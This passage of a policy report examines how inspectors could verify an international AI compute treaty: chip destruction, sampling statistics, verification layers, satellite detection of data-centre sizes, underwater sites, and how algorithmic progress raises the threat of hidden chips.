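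Repairs are another opportunity for cheating. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At the same rate, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 47 a day. Many interruptions don't involve a dead chip, but they give the owner a regular excuse to take hardware out of the building. Inspectors would need cameras at the exits and a record of every chip that leaves. Harack and colleagues think that inspecting all the world's chips frequently would be infeasible, but that a reasonable number of inspectors could check each site once and return for repairs and random visits.

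### Destroying chips

Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise, an owner could remove chips from the register by saying they had failed. Scher and colleagues leave the detailed procedures to an annex.

Many ways of disabling a chip are reversible. An owner can switch a server back on, and a workshop can remount a processor removed from its circuit board. Excessive voltage or heat can ruin a processor permanently, but the processor may look undamaged, so inspectors would have to test it afterwards. Shredding or grinding is more convincing because inspectors can see that the silicon is in fragments, which nobody can turn back into a working circuit. The machine has to break the processor itself, because someone may be able to salvage the chips if it only crushes the server's case.

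Inspectors also need to test chips before shredding, because fragments won't show whether the chips worked. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so an owner who slipped 1,000 dead chips into a batch could keep working ones worth about $31 million. Inspectors could test a random sample, watch the entire batch enter the shredder, and weigh the material before and after to check that nobody had diverted any. They would not have to worry about counting the same chip twice, as they would with sealed warhead containers, because an owner can't resubmit a shredded chip.

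Secrecy should be a smaller obstacle for chips than for warheads, which inspectors have to authenticate without learning their design. Foreign governments can buy many AI chips and study them. The fast memory beside the processor loses its contents without power, so an owner who keeps the server's storage drives can hand over an unplugged chip without revealing the AI model it was running. Harack and colleagues expect that inspectors walking through a data centre would see little except the layout, equipment and connections they had come to check.

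Access to chip factories would be more contentious. Companies such as TSMC and Nvidia depend on trade secrets that inspectors could expose by watching production closely, and Harack and colleagues expect the companies and their governments to resist. Armed forces may also refuse to reveal where all their chips are. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI hardware away from military sites where possible, so that inspectors counting chips don't see anything more sensitive.

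### What a random sample can find

Inspectors don't have to test every chip on a list to find out whether many of the entries are false. Suppose that 1 per cent are false because the chip is missing, dead or a cheaper model. A randomly chosen entry then has a 0.99 chance of being genuine. The chance that 300 of them are all genuine is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so the chance of finding at least one false entry is:

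1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The number of checks needed depends on the share of false entries and hardly at all on the length of the list, so a sample of 300 works almost as well for 50 million chips as for 50,000. For a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry, the number of checks is roughly three divided by that share.

| False entries in a list of 50 million | Share | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
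| 500,000 | 1% | 300 |
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 |
| 40,000 | 0.08% | 3,700 |
| 79 | 0.00016% | 1.9 million |

The last two rows show how many H100s it would take to repeat Grok 4's training, or to reach the draft treaty's limit, within a year. A few thousand checks would probably expose a declaration that left out enough chips to repeat that training, but inspectors would need almost two million checks to have the same chance of exposing one that left out just enough to reach the limit.

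These figures assume that inspectors choose each chip independently and always recognise a false one. If they recognised only half, 300 checks would have a 78 per cent chance of finding one. If the false chips filled whole eight-chip servers, and inspectors saved time by testing every chip in 38 servers, they would test 304 chips but have only a 32 per cent chance of finding a false one. Inspectors also have to arrive soon after announcing their choice, or the owner could move genuine chips to the places they chose.

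Testing a sample of declared chips cannot reveal undeclared ones, just as inspecting listed bunkers cannot reveal warheads in an unlisted one. If a state has 1 million chips and declares 900,000, all of them genuine, inspectors will find no false entries whether they test 300 chips or the whole list.

Inspectors could do much better by sampling from the manufacturer's records instead. If those records list all 1 million chips, about 30 of 300 randomly chosen serial numbers should belong to chips that the state left out, and the state would have to explain where those chips were. This method can't find chips that are missing from the manufacturer's records, and a state that controls its own chip makers may be able to alter those records. Inspectors would then have to search for the physical chips.

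### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance by itself, including the absence of hidden data centres.

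Sensors inside a known data centre can't find an unknown one, so the technological layers also need methods for dealing with hidden sites. One is to build chips or servers that stop working properly without regular permission, which would soon make a hidden site useless. Another is to follow random samples of chips from the factory to their destruction. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that existing chips would be a challenge. Inspectors would have to find an old chip before they could add a control to it, and an attacker might be able to bypass that control. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies in 2024. Many of the proposed tools don't exist yet or haven't been tested against a determined attacker.

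Whistleblowing, interviews and espionage have a longer history. Large AI projects need many people. Meta's Llama 3 paper, for example, lists 529 contributors, not counting everyone who built or maintained the data centres. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful about relying on staff, because a government could employ only trusted people at a secret site and keep inspectors from meeting them. Intelligence agencies don't need the host's cooperation, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But an agency may keep a discovery quiet to protect a source.

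Baker and colleagues treat satellite images, suppliers' records and inspections of suspicious buildings as supplements, because a determined state could evade them. These methods may still force a cheater to involve more people. For example, a state that hid a data centre under water might have to hire one of the few companies with experience building such centres, and an employee could report it.

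### How small a site can be found

The best evidence on how size affects detection comes from sites that nobody was trying to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test sample, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents. It missed all four sites below that size, the largest of which used 3.2 megawatts. Four is a small sample, but cooling equipment is a plausible explanation for the misses.

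| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Possible lookalikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Hundreds of known data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines and factories |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in about 2,000 square metres, and few buildings that small have cooling towers. A site with 100 of them fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

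Deliberate concealment makes even large sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They base their estimate of the largest possible hidden cluster on ownership records. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect further work to leave about a million unaccounted for. That million is a rough upper limit on what someone could hide, and they have no evidence that anyone has hidden that many.

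Electricity records could help investigators find large sites. Harack and colleagues suggest comparing a state's declarations with foreign estimates of its power grid, perhaps on a secure computer that would keep both sides' data private. But a state could generate a site's power off the grid. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much electricity.

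A cheater could also divide the chips among many small sites. A hundred containers with 100 H100-equivalents each would have the same total power as one 10,000-chip site, but none would have distinctive cooling equipment. MIRI warns that monitoring only large data centres would encourage this. Dividing the chips would require good network connections and people to look after every site, so whistleblowers and records of missing chips might still expose the cheating.

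### Data centres under water

Several writers have suggested that a state could hide chips on the seabed. Teague and colleagues studied this for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, using calculations rather than trials at sea. They found that power and cooling would be manageable, but the constant repairs would be extremely difficult.

Satellites would probably not detect the heat. For a cluster that releases 200 megawatts, the slowest current that keeps the warming below 0.3°C is:

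current = heat ÷ (heat capacity of seawater × temperature rise × width × depth of mixing)

With a heat capacity of 4 million joules per cubic metre per degree, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, this gives about 0.17 metres a second. Coastal currents are usually faster, and sea temperatures naturally vary by more than 0.3°C. In a calm lake, even 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C, which would be easier to detect.

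Listening devices would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometres, which generally means inside the other state's territorial waters. The transformers' hum would also sound similar to that of wind farms, ships and pumping stations.

Construction on the seabed would be easier to notice because only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the necessary power cables. But tracking these ships would not reveal work finished before monitoring began. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be an easier way to cheat. Investigators should therefore probably spend more effort on warehouses than on the seabed.

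### Whether an agreement can tolerate missing chips

A missed site matters more when the limit on training runs is strict than when it is loose. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than three days but take about eight years to reach 10²⁷. Satellites that reliably found sites of that size could therefore help enforce the highest limit, but not the lowest. Even a container of 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ operations in less than ten months.

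A small hidden stock would probably become less of a threat over time, because chips break and need power, and their owner would have to find replacements without alerting anyone. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if governments controlled every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement began. The hidden stock could then only shrink. Baker and colleagues accept that some methods would leave a small share of computing unaccounted for. They doubt that governments could prevent the spread of any particular AI capability forever. They think verification should help governments understand the newest capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them.

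Scher and colleagues argue that even a small share of missing chips can be dangerous, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. Progress can be faster, as with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone brought a roughly sevenfold reduction.

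Unlike a hidden warhead, a hidden stock of AI chips can become more powerful as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the stock would have to lose two-thirds of its chips annually to stay equally dangerous. Suppose a state hides 50,000 chips and a fifth of the remaining chips fail each year. After three years it has 25,600 left, but with algorithms 27 times as efficient, they can do as much as about 690,000 could at the start.

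The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an agreement can also slow algorithmic research. Scher and colleagues would ban much of it for this reason. If the ban worked, hidden chips would gradually become less of a threat as they broke down, and governments could tolerate some errors in the original count. But they would have to verify what researchers were doing as well as where the chips were.

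Without such a ban, a number of hidden chips that seemed acceptable at the start would soon be too many. After two years of threefold annual improvements, producing a model like Grok 4 within a year would take about 4,400 hidden H100s instead of 40,000. Those 4,400 chips would need less than half the power of the smallest sites that satellites reliably detect.
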